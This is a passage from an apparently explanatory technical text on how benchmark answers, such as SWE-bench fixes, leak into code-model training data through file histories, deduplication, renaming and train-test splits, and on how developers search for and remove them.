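Keeping the newest version of a file can leave the answers to benchmarks made from real bug fixes in the training data. In SWE-bench, the best known of these, a model has to fix a reported problem in a project's code as it stood at the time. The reference answer is the maintainers' own fix, which normally stays in the file through later edits.

Chopra traced 2,229 of these fixes through the histories of the 12 Python projects they came from. A later version counted as containing a fix if it had at least 90% of the fix's substantial added lines, word for word. The typical fix was in 18 later versions on the project's main line of development, and in 24 when other branches were included. The count is less reliable for the 23% of fixes with only one or two substantial added lines, since so few lines can sometimes match by coincidence.

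Deduplication doesn't reliably remove these answers, because it always keeps one file from each group. If that file is the newest, it probably contains the fix. Chopra inferred this from the script's rule and did not trace individual fixes. Deduplication also compares training files only with one another, so it doesn't remove a benchmark answer that appears only once in the training data.

Developers search the training data for text from the benchmarks. StarCoder2's developers removed files that contained a description or solution from HumanEval or MBPP, even if the spacing differed. Guo and colleagues removed any file that shared a run of ten words with the test data. Huang and colleagues applied a similar ten-word rule to OpenCoder's fine-tuning data and also removed examples that contained function names from the benchmarks.

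Renaming can defeat these searches too. Every run of ten words in `f` includes `total`, again ignoring punctuation. If `f` were a benchmark solution, a search for matching runs would therefore miss a copy with that one variable renamed, unless the copy still had the benchmark's English description.

With project histories, the order of searching and deduplication also matters. Searching after deduplication takes less computation, because only about two copies of the code remain. But if the search deletes the version of a file that deduplication kept, the training data may be left with a much older version or none. Searching first deletes every version with the fix, and deduplication can then keep the newest version without it. That version is out of date but close to what the benchmark gives the model.

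### Splitting by project or date

Keeping all of a project's files on the same side of the split reduces the overlap between training and test data. It also stops a model from learning a project's habits, such as its names for data types, and then using them on the test.

Java-Large is split by project, but 8.9% of its test files still had a copy in training because different projects can contain the same files. *Idioms* (2025), a study of models that reconstruct source code from compiled programs, notes that a whole project can also have a near-copy under another name, often an older version or one with small changes. The study therefore used MinHash to group similar projects before splitting its dataset, and kept only one project from each group.

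Splitting by date means training on older code and testing on newer code. This protects a test only if the code in the newer files is itself new, but as Allamanis notes, a developer can paste old code into a new file. A project started this month may include a library from 2015, and a copy of `f` with `total` renamed would look new by its date, hash and 5-grams. Researchers who split by date still have to compare the test programs with the older code, preferably after replacing variable names with placeholders.
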